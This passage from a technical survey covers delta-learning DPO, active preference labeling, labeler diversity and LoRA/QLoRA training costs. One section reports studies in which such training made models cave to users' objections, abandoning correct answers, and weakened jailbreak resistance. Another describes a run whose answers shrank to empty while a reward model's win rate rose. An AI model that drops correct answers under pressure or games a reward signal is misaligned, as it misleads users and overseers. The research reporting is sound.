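Training the model to imitate answers with three bold sections lowered the number of bold sections it produced, while training it with DPO to prefer three sections over two raised the number more than thirteenfold. The controls with reversed and equal pairs show that DPO does not always add bold text. The number exceeded three because the DPO loss only compares the two answers and has no target of three. In one example, the trained model put almost every word in bold.

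A second experiment used ordinary answer quality. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50,000 prompts, and the researchers trained it to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B. Because the preferred answers were its own, none could be better than what the model could already write. Its average on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. SFT on its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 is small enough to be partly chance, but the three results together fit the hypothesis.

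An experiment on mathematical reasoning fits this account less well. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted one model's solutions by whether the final answer was correct and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on every combination. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, raising the mathematics score from 71.1 to 73.0, but even the reverse preference produced a gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful difference lies in the reasoning steps rather than the final answer. Part of the gain may also come from preference training on such solutions in general, whichever one is labelled "chosen".

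### Why two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model that answers yes or no. Each input x is a list of random numbers. The correct answer is yes if the weighted sum ⟨θ\*, x⟩ is at least zero, where θ\* is a hidden list of weights. A model has its own weights θ and answers yes if ⟨θ, x⟩ is at least zero. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ\*. The model is always right when the angle is 0° and right half the time when it is 90°, so the cosine of the angle, α, measures how good the model is.

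Now take a student θ₀ and two teachers, θ⁺ and θ⁻, where θ⁺ is the better one. If all the lists have length 1, each splits into a part that points along θ\* and an error e at right angles to it:

θ₀ = α₀θ\* + e₀, θ⁺ = α⁺θ\* + e⁺, θ⁻ = α⁻θ\* + e⁻.

Training makes the student more likely to give the answer of θ⁺ and less likely to give that of θ⁻. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student in the direction

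θ⁺ − θ⁻ = (α⁺ − α⁻)θ\* + (e⁺ − e⁻).

The first term points toward the truth whenever θ⁺ is better than θ⁻, however bad both are. The second term is noise. A small step improves the student if

(α⁺ − α⁻)(1 − α₀²) > α₀⟨e₀, e⁺ − e⁻⟩.

The right-hand side is large only if the teachers' errors line up with the student's. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the right-hand side is close to zero for most pairs of teachers. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

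The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, stopping training at the best point gives the student an accuracy of about 80.2%. After that, the teachers' errors add up faster than the useful signal, and training indefinitely would lower the student's accuracy to about 57%, below both teachers. The proof also assumes that the teachers' errors are random. Real language models learn from much the same text and probably share many mistakes, so the proof explains how delta learning can work but doesn't predict how well it will work.

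### How big a gap, and how good an answer

Geng and colleagues tested the practical limits by pairing all seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Tülu 3's pairs and the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B both have gaps above that level, which helps explain why they tied.

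The chosen answers also need a minimum quality. Answers from Qwen 1.5B, the only chosen model much weaker than the student, helped less than the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers would suggest. But once the chosen model was about as good as the student, better answers added little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model produced larger gains than SFT on answers from the 72B model.

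Two combinations made the student worse: Qwen 72B over 32B, and 72B over 14B. In both cases, the rejected answers were much better than anything the student could write, and training made both the chosen and the rejected answers less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behavior. A group that follows this recipe should therefore take chosen answers from a model at least roughly as good as its own, and rejected answers from a model clearly worse than both.

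A wider gap between the two models can also improve scores in subjects the training data doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues trained on pairs of mathematics solutions, keeping a 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected solutions and using stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores barely changed, but scores in science and programming kept rising.

### The recipe in SmolLM3 and Olmo 3

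The SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 teams applied the same idea by pairing Qwen3 32B with the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* presents a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning and outperforms Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. That comparison reflects the whole training process, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs. According to BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a summary of Hugging Face's guide, the SmolLM3 team replaced DPO with a related method, anchored preference optimization. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, which also gives evidence that models learn more from pairs with a clear contrast.

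The effect of the pairs is easier to see in *Olmo 3* (2025), which compares DPO with further SFT on the same chosen answers. Few open models show their reasoning, so the team could not assemble the varied pool of models that a judge would need and used the two Qwen3 models instead. AIME is a mathematics competition and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Olmo 3 Think 7B, development version | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
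|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these tests, so it was a strong teacher. Olmo 3 kept the clear gap between the two models and the absence of a judge from Geng and colleagues' method. Imitating even this strong model harmed the student, perhaps because the student had already seen better examples during SFT. In another comparison, DPO raised the average from 70.1 to 72.7, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning without DPO raised it to 71.9, and using both raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single evaluation.

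The team changed the recipe for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat. They turned off Qwen's written reasoning and added pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The judged pairs brought no improvement at first, because nearly all the models in the pool were good and their answers differed too little. The team then had weak models answer every prompt and always used the worst answer as the rejected one in the pair. Zephyr's developers had avoided always rejecting the worst answer, but their pool had contained many poor models. A mix of judged and delta pairs worked better than either kind alone.

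The Olmo 3 team also added 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Because larger models write longer answers, the size rule makes the student wordy. To limit this, the team filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs, keeping only those whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This made the model's answers shorter and lowered some mathematics scores, but team members almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models. The version with shorter answers also scored better after reinforcement learning. From SFT to DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model rose from 21.8 to 43.3 on AlpacaEval and from 65.1 to 79.6 on MATH, with almost no change on IFEval.

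### Unwanted differences between the two models

Two models differ in more than length. In the bold-section test, DPO amplified a one-section difference until the answers were unreadable. With a fixed pair of models, it could do the same to any habit that is more common in the larger one.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put this into a formula. Suppose a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share p⁺ of the larger model's answers and a smaller share p⁻ of the other's. Someone who always picks the answer with the list, and flips a coin if both or neither have one, finds the chosen answer with probability

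1/2 + (p⁺ − p⁻)/2.

If a feature appears in 80% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones, a model can identify the chosen answer 70% of the time without considering quality, by picking the answer with the feature and guessing when both or neither have it. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help. If many models contribute, the feature sometimes appears in the rejected answer instead, which makes the shortcut less reliable.

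Curci and colleagues' experiments are much less favorable to delta learning than those of Geng and colleagues. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points on average over four tests when trained on the original judged pairs from many models, but lost 0.1 points when trained on pairs from only two models, averaged across several such combinations. Answer length may be part of the reason. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B 82% of the time, whereas the chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. But pairs from two OLMo 2 models, whose answers hardly differed in length, also did poorly. The two studies also trained different students, and Geng and colleagues tuned the amount of data, so the disagreement remains unresolved. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, the average improved for three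 of four students, but all four stayed well below their results with judged data.

The most serious side effect is that the model becomes less honest with the user. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they could answer correctly and then objected, for example with "That's wrong! Try again." Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. It switched 35% of the time when trained on only the delta pairs, and 0.6% when those pairs were reversed. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and Olmo evidently picked up this difference.

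Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples contain a factual correction by the user, and the chosen answer doesn't give in to the user in any of them. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made little difference. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with answers from the two Qwen3 models, the rate for Tülu 3 8B also more than doubled. The original judged pairs had lowered it slightly.

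Safety can suffer in the same way. Geng and colleagues' best model refused openly dangerous requests about as often as before, but its average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's pairs instead lowered the score to 79.1. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the model that wrote the rejected responses was the better example of resisting jailbreaks.

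### Benchmark gains and what users want

Olmo 3's DPO stage made the model better at mathematics but worse at standing by a correct answer, and the benchmark averages reflected only the improvement. The decline matters for alignment because InstructGPT's definition of user intent includes truthfulness. The 11 tests in Geng and colleagues' main table mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and programming. Only AlpacaEval measures preferences, and it uses those of a language model. None of these experiments collected users' judgments of whether the trained model served them better.

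Delta learning also puts no judgment about users into the preference data, except the assumption that they would prefer the larger model's answer. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but doubtful for length, tone or readiness to agree. A small group can check it with little effort before generating any data, because it has only two models to compare. Across 15 pairs of teachers, Blank and colleagues found that the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. Testing both models for wordiness, resistance to jailbreaks and behavior under pushback would therefore show early what the student is likely to learn besides better answers.

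## Choosing which answers people should label

Zephyr's preferences came from GPT-4, and delta learning used no judgments. Neither is enough for a developer who needs to know what particular groups of people, such as nurses or speakers of a language that strong models handle badly, want. That developer has to ask people, and the budget soon runs out at a dollar or more per comparison. Active learning is the old idea of asking only the questions whose answers will teach a model the most. In preference alignment, it means choosing which prompts and pairs of answers to show labelers.

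### What one label is worth

Suppose the reward model predicts that one answer will win with probability p. The entropy of the choice measures, in bits, how uncertain the outcome is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When the reward model assigns one of two answers a 95% chance of being preferred, the entropy of its prediction is 0.29 bits. For a pair where that chance is 55%, the entropy is 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1. If labeling either pair costs a dollar, the second label seems to provide about 3.5 times as much information.

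That is only an upper limit, because 55% can mean two different things. The reward model may have learned that people are almost evenly split, in which case the next label is a coin toss and teaches next to nothing. Or it may simply have seen too little data. To tell these apart, researchers train an ensemble of reward models that start from different random weights, and compare their predictions p₁, p₂ and so on. The expected information from a label is then

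H(average of the pₖ) − average of the H(pₖ).

If every member of the ensemble predicts 55%, both terms are 0.99 bits and the label is worth 0 bits. If half predict 95% and half predict 15%, the average is still 55%, but the second term falls to 0.45 bits and the label is worth 0.54 bits. A label for a pair with an average prediction of 95% can be worth at most 0.29 bits.

Researchers disagree about whether to label pairs of answers that are nearly tied. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, discard pairs for which the typical ensemble member gives neither answer more than about a 71% chance of being better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats pairs with a small difference in reward as the most informative ones to label. Finding out which of two similar answers is better takes more labels, but a mistake there does users little harm. With a small budget, choosing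 pairs on which the ensemble disagrees seems better than choosing pairs with similar rewards.

### Learning while the labels arrive

Ordinary RLHF is offline: it collects all its comparisons, on answers from the starting model, before training begins. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update both models after every 64 labels. The team, at Google DeepMind, started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT. Each round works as follows:

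1. The current language model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The reward model, a copy of the language model with 100 small extra networks on top, produces 100 predictions for each of the 120 possible pairs per prompt. The algorithm selects the pair whose predictions vary most.
3. A labeler chooses the better answer in each of the 64 selected pairs.
4. These choices update the reward model's main estimate, and then each of the 100 small networks separately.
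5. The reward model's new predictions guide an update of the language model, first on the same prompts and then on 64 fresh ones that need no labels.

Each small network adds a fixed random function to a trained one. Training pulls the 100 predictions together where there are plenty of labels, and the random functions keep them apart elsewhere, so a wide spread indicates a lack of data. The small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

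In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about water in food as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between them could not teach the model much. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

The update in step 5 changes the probability of an answer y, compared with another answer y′, in proportion to

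P(y preferred to y′) − 1/2 + ε.

A KL penalty keeps the model near a moving average of its own recent weights rather than near a frozen reference model. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal for each answer. If the reward model gives y an 80% chance of being preferred to y′, the signals without the nudge are +0.3 for y and −0.3 for y′. With an ε of 0.05, for example, they become +0.35 and −0.25. Without the nudge, performance rose for a while and then collapsed, and a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. The nudge may work by countering a weakness already seen in DPO, where training can lower the probability of both answers.

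The team also tried updating the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model. This was better than offline RLHF but clearly worse than the full algorithm.

### 20,000 labels against 200,000

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. This measured gain of more than ten times comes from the whole algorithm (frequent updates, the nudge and the selection of pairs), so it does not show how much selection contributes on its own.

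The paper's more striking figure, that a million labels would do the work of a billion, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

and extended both curves. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve runs to 5,000 times the largest amount of data behind it. The result is also sensitive to the exponents b. The two published comparisons imply that the new algorithm's exponent is about 2.2 times that of offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 10% lower, the thousandfold gain would shrink to roughly 430.

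A simulator, rather than people, labeled the answers in these experiments. It scored both answers with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, then picked one at random, using the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into the probability of choosing each. The same simulator measured the win rates on 1,000 new prompts. Asghari and colleagues argue that results are more likely to carry over to people when the simulator is more complex than the model being trained.

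That argument is reasonable, but the simulator is easier to learn from than a crowd. It has a single, stable set of preferences and makes exactly the kind of random errors that the algorithm assumes, whereas people get tired, misread answers and have lasting disagreements. We also can't tell from the win rates whether the model became better or only learned the simulator's quirks. The label counts leave out tuning, for which the team had another 1,000 prompts and free use of the simulator. A small developer would have to pay for that feedback or borrow settings.

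### A small annotator with confidence weights

A simpler approach is to collect a modest set of human labels once, train a small model on them, and have it label everything else. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, add a weight for how confident the small model is. Their annotators have only 125 million or 500 million parameters, and they train them with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. If the annotator gives the two answers scores s⁺ and s⁻, with s⁺ the higher, the pair's weight is

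C = 2 · (σ(s⁺ − s⁻) − 0.5).

The larger model then trains on the DPO loss multiplied by C. A pair gets a weight of 0.9 if the annotator is 95% sure of its label, and 0.1 if it is 55% sure. This weighting favors confident pairs, whereas active learning favors uncertain ones. Uncertain pairs are useful to ask a person about, but machine-made labels for them are unreliable.

In the test below, the annotator learned from 30% of the human labels, and the larger model trained only on the annotator's labels for the remaining 70%. The comparison model trained on all the human labels with ordinary DPO. Each score is how often a separate reward model rated the trained model's answer above its SFT version's, so 50% means no improvement. The first three rows use HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, and the last uses summaries of Reddit posts.

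| Data | OPT 1.3B, all human labels | OPT 1.3B, 30% and weights | Qwen 2.5 7B, all human labels | Qwen 2.5 7B, 30% and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Helpfulness | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Both | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Average | 66.4 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 70.6 |

With 20% of the labels, the method scored 70.3, compared with 69.7 for the full set. These are single runs, so the two scores are best treated as tied. Even 20% of HH-RLHF is at least 14,000 human labels, which are still expensive to collect.

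The machine annotator agreed with the human labels only about 65% of the time, so it seems odd that it can replace people at all. Most of the advantage appears to come from the weights. When Afzali and colleagues used the machine labels without them, results were within about a point of those with human labels on the same pairs. The weights reduce the influence of close comparisons, on which people's choices are also noisy. The evaluation may also favor the method, because the judge was a reward model and could share some of the annotator's biases. As in the study by Asghari and colleagues, nobody asked people which answers they preferred.

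More labels for the annotator soon stopped improving accuracy. The 125-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60.4% with 10% of the data to 64.8% with 30%, but was only 64.9% with 50%. Increasing the annotator's size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy only a little, from 62.5% to 65.7%.

### Labels against computation

Collecting all the labels before training is easier to organize than using Asghari and colleagues' algorithm, which needs a labeling service that stays online throughout training. At 64 labels per round, 20,000 labels take more than 300 rounds, with the GPUs idle during labeling and the labelers idle during training. Both models train throughout, which takes 288 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, before counting activations. The labels may also be less useful to other projects, since the algorithm picks them to fill gaps in one particular reward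 model.

Generating answers is the other large expense. The algorithm generates 32 answers for every label it uses, compared with about four in the offline version. But it needs only a tenth as many labels to reach the same quality, so by this rough count the two generate similar numbers of answers.

AERO has a fuller account of the costs. The language model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each of 20 small reward networks votes for its favorite. If the votes are split, the pair goes to an outside labeler. If they mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. The ensemble never trains on its own labels, which matched the outside labeler's 76.4% of the time. These are the totals for three runs with Llama 3.2 1B:

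| Method | Outside labels | Answers generated | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERO | 81,800 | 3.84 million | about 160 |
| Online DPO | 192,000 | 0.38 million | about 67 |

AERO saved 110,200 labels but used about 93 extra GPU-hours. If people provide the labels at Lambert's estimate of a dollar each, this saves money as long as a GPU-hour costs less than about $1,200. With AI labels at a cent each, the break-even price drops to about $12, and there is much less reason to be selective. Singhal and colleagues also used a reward model in place of people. On AlpacaEval, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% and online DPO scored 40.5%, but on Arena-Hard neither was clearly better than the starting model.

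Selection can also take more time than its gains justify. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one selection rule with random choice in online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule took 20.2 times as long per round as random choice and brought no consistent gain. In the harmlessness test with GPT-5-mini as judge, random pairs gave higher win rates for all three models tested, and the largest gap was 85% to 66%. However, the rule did prevent some runs with a 2-billion-parameter model from collapsing.

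This result does not rule out the other two methods. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the model's answers were unpredictable, and then chose the pairs with the *widest* gap in DPO's implicit reward. They did not use an ensemble to detect a lack of data. When Singhal and colleagues replaced their rule with random assignment at the same average rate, the win rate was lower at every label budget. A developer should still try random selection first, since it requires no extra resources.

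Oh and colleagues also show how misleading a simulated labeler can be. In one run, the model's answers grew shorter until all 16 sampled answers were empty, while its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%.

### Whose preferences a small label set represents

A small set of labels can still come from many people. For example, 20,000 labels could come from 40 labelers judging 500 pairs each or from 2,000 labelers judging ten each. Having more labelers makes it more likely that minorities are represented. If one user in twenty has a particular need, ten randomly chosen labelers have a 60% chance of including nobody with that need, while forty have a 13% chance. In practice, labelers are not a random sample. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that RLHF moved models toward the opinions of liberal, wealthier and more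 educated people, and away from those of older and religious people.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of labelers changes a model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Raters differed on about 85% of the answers, and men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those from models trained on men's ratings. The effect was modest but consistent across seven models.

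Training can make a model almost always give the answer that only a small majority of labelers prefer. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the starting model is equally likely to give either. The Bradley–Terry model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. With β = 0.1, the model that best satisfies the KL-limited objective is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely to give A as B.

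Methods that save labels can make this worse. AERO discards pairs that look evenly split, and confidence weighting almost ignores them. That is sensible if the splits come from careless labeling. But disagreement can also reflect different interpretations or values, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues, and then the filter removes the questions on which users differ. In an experiment by Ali and colleagues, averaging the raters' scores reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings.

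People also can't label an answer that the model never writes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 language models. When struggling with a loss, for example, some users want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. Only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, at almost no cost. Zhang and colleagues also released 233,319 human comparisons collected in this way, which a small group can use before paying for its own.

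Some labelers may have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that even methods designed to respect disagreement assume that the preferences exist. On an unfamiliar question, a person may make up a preference on the spot and give a different one next week. A developer can check for this by showing labelers a few dozen of their earlier pairs again, with the order of the answers reversed.

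## LoRA: training a small part of the model on one graphics card

Choosing data and labels carefully does little to reduce the memory training needs. Full DPO on a model with 8 billion parameters needs 144 GB, most of it for gradients and optimizer state. Only weights that change during training require these, so LoRA avoids most of them by freezing the original weights.

### Two small matrices per layer

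Most of a language model's parameters sit in large weight matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of such a matrix W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept W fixed and learned the change to it as the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096, where r is called the rank. At rank 16, A and B have 131,072 entries between them, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. But the change to the layer's output is then always a mixture of at most 16 fixed patterns. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning mostly makes changes of this simple kind.

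Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the original. The constant α scales the addition, and dividing by r keeps the first updates about the same size at any rank. After training, the developer can add (α/r)BA to W once, and the model runs as fast as before. The developer can instead store A and B, together called an adapter, in a small file and swap it for others as needed. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

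LoRA also needs less computation, as Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from an AI company, shows with a short count. For each token, training an N × N matrix takes three steps of N² multiplications each:

1. Calculate the layer's output.
2. Pass the gradient back to the layer before.
3. Calculate the gradient for W itself.

LoRA skips the third step because W does not change, and adds 6Nr multiplications for A and B. The total falls from 3N² to 2N² + 6Nr. For N = 4,096, that is 67% of the original at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. LoRA does not reduce the computation needed to generate answers, so it helps less in reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating them.

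### Frozen weights in four bits

Once LoRA has removed most of the optimizer's records, the frozen weights take up the most memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores them in about 4 bits each instead of 16. It splits the weights into blocks of 64, divides each block by its largest absolute value so that every weight lies between −1 and 1, and replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 fixed values. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so these values are close together near zero (−0.09, 0, 0.08, 0.16) and further apart at the ends (0.72, 1).

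To reverse the scaling, the software must also keep one number per block. Stored in 32 bits, these numbers would add half a bit per weight. Compressing them too reduces this to 0.127 bits, for a total of 4.127 bits per weight. During training, the software converts the weights back to 16 bits for each calculation, and gradients pass through them to A and B, which stay in 16 bits.

Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB card in 24 hours. In their tests on smaller models, QLoRA matched full fine-tuning as long as every linear layer had an adapter. Türkoğlu points out that they did not establish that it matches full fine-tuning for their 33- and 65-billion-parameter models. An 8-billion-parameter model is close in size to the models they did compare, but those comparisons used SFT, not preference training.

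### The memory sum with an adapter

According to Thinking Machines Lab, a rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.70 billion parameters. The table below assumes 16 bytes per trained parameter, as for full fine-tuning, and again leaves out activations.

| Training an 8-billion-parameter model | Frozen weights | Trained weights and their records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 128 GB | 128 GB |
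| LoRA, rank 16 | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | 16.7 GB |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 16 GB | 11.2 GB | 27.2 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 4.1 GB | 0.7 GB | 4.8 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 256 | 4.1 GB | 11.2 GB | 15.3 GB |

Every setup except full fine-tuning and rank-256 LoRA fits on a 24 GB card. The QLoRA totals are a little low. Dettmers and colleagues measured 5.0 GB for the compressed weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, while 4.127 bits per weight would give 3.6 GB, so 6 GB is a safer allowance for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

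LoRA training still needs memory for activations, because gradients have to pass through the frozen layers. Dettmers and colleagues report that, when training on one short text at a time, the gradients passing between layers take up 567 MB, compared with 26 MB for the adapter itself. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them reduced the 567 MB to 18 MB. With recomputation, the spare 7 GB in a rank-16 LoRA run is enough for answers of ordinary length, but long reasoning traces would quickly exhaust it.

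*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B with a rank-16 adapter, making three passes over about 4,000 pairs in about six hours on one 40 GB A100. At that speed, one pass over UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, with one pair each, would take about 32 hours. Zephyr's runs took 32 to 64 GPU-hours on sixteen larger cards. The comparison is rough because the texts differ in length, but LoRA seems to make the job fit on one card without greatly reducing the GPU-hours needed.

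### When LoRA equals full fine-tuning

Studies before 2025 disagreed about how much quality LoRA loses. Thinking Machines Lab suspected that poor settings could explain some of the disagreement, so it searched for the best learning rate for each condition. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, and with full fine-tuning, on two public datasets: Tülu 3's example answers and OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. It measured how well each model predicted the example answers, but did not have a judge compare newly generated answers.

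At high ranks, LoRA's learning curves were nearly the same as those of full fine-tuning. Low-rank runs followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, with higher ranks keeping up for longer. After falling behind, they kept improving but learned less from each step. With a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, though the team thought these differences might be due to chance.

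The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit over 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, a factor of 15 seemed to work better, because B starts at zero and the adapter has little effect until B grows. The best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Thinking Machines Lab cannot fully explain the factor of ten, but a small group can use it to set a LoRA rate from a published rate for full fine-tuning. The DPO run on Llama 3.1 8B used a rate of 0.000005, ten times Zephyr's.

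A poorly chosen learning rate can greatly reduce LoRA's accuracy, so a study that uses the same rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning provides little evidence about LoRA. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a fully fine-tuned model solved 20.4% of a set of two-step problems within 64 attempts. Rank-32 LoRA solved only 4.8% at the same learning rate. At four times that rate, it solved 17.4% and 17.8% in two runs, and the difference from full fine-tuning was within the normal variation between full fine-tuning runs. The effect was smaller in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), where models had to recognize unsafe prompts. A properly chosen rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points to 84.5%, compared with 84.1% for full fine-tuning.

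### When it falls behind

LoRA did worse in three situations that Thinking Machines Lab tested. The first was when the dataset was too large for the adapter. As a rough guide, the team cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and notes that typical training text carries about 1 bit per token. At those rates, a rank-16 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B could memorize about 88 million tokens, and a rank-256 adapter 1.4 billion. Zephyr's 200,000 SFT dialogues, at perhaps 1,000 tokens each, would exceed the first limit but not the second. These limits are probably too strict, because a model can learn usefully from a dataset without memorizing all of it. The team does not claim it can predict when LoRA will fall behind.

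When trained on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and raising the rank did not close the gap. Both methods did best with small batches, so this limitation matters little to a group with one card.

The third situation was using adapters only on the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had originally recommended. Each block of the network also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which holds most of the parameters. Rank-128 adapters on the MLPs beat rank-256 adapters on the attention layers, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Using adapters on both the MLPs and the attention layers was no better than using them on the MLPs alone.

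*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a more recent result that doesn't fit this account. It trained Qwen3 8B on 2,700 example conversations to handle insurance claims. A language model judge gave the fully fine-tuned model 4.47 for completing the task and the rank-128 LoRA model 2.10. Full fine-tuning also did better in customer support and travel booking, and raising the rank from 32 to 128 hardly helped. An adapter of either rank should easily have enough capacity for such a small dataset. Either the LoRA runs needed different settings, or long procedures require changes to the weights that no low-rank matrix can express, as the title suggests. A group whose users need a chatbot to follow a fixed series of steps should test whether LoRA can teach the model those steps before relying on it.

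### How much a reward can teach

Thinking Machines Lab found that in reinforcement learning, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on two collections of mathematics problems and Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder one, using an algorithm similar to GRPO. LoRA also did well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

The explanation lies in how little a reward tells the model. In supervised training, every token of an example answer is new information. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer itself and learns only whether it was correct, which is at most one bit. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each:

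10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits.

A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. If each can store 2 bits, the adapter can hold almost 19 times the information in the rewards.

Two later results broadly agree. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*, named after the study, includes a 500-step run on mathematics problems with the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. A rank-1 adapter trained at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning matched its reward curve. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model on its own reflections about failed attempts, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024, a gap of about 1.6 points on a test with only 30 problems.

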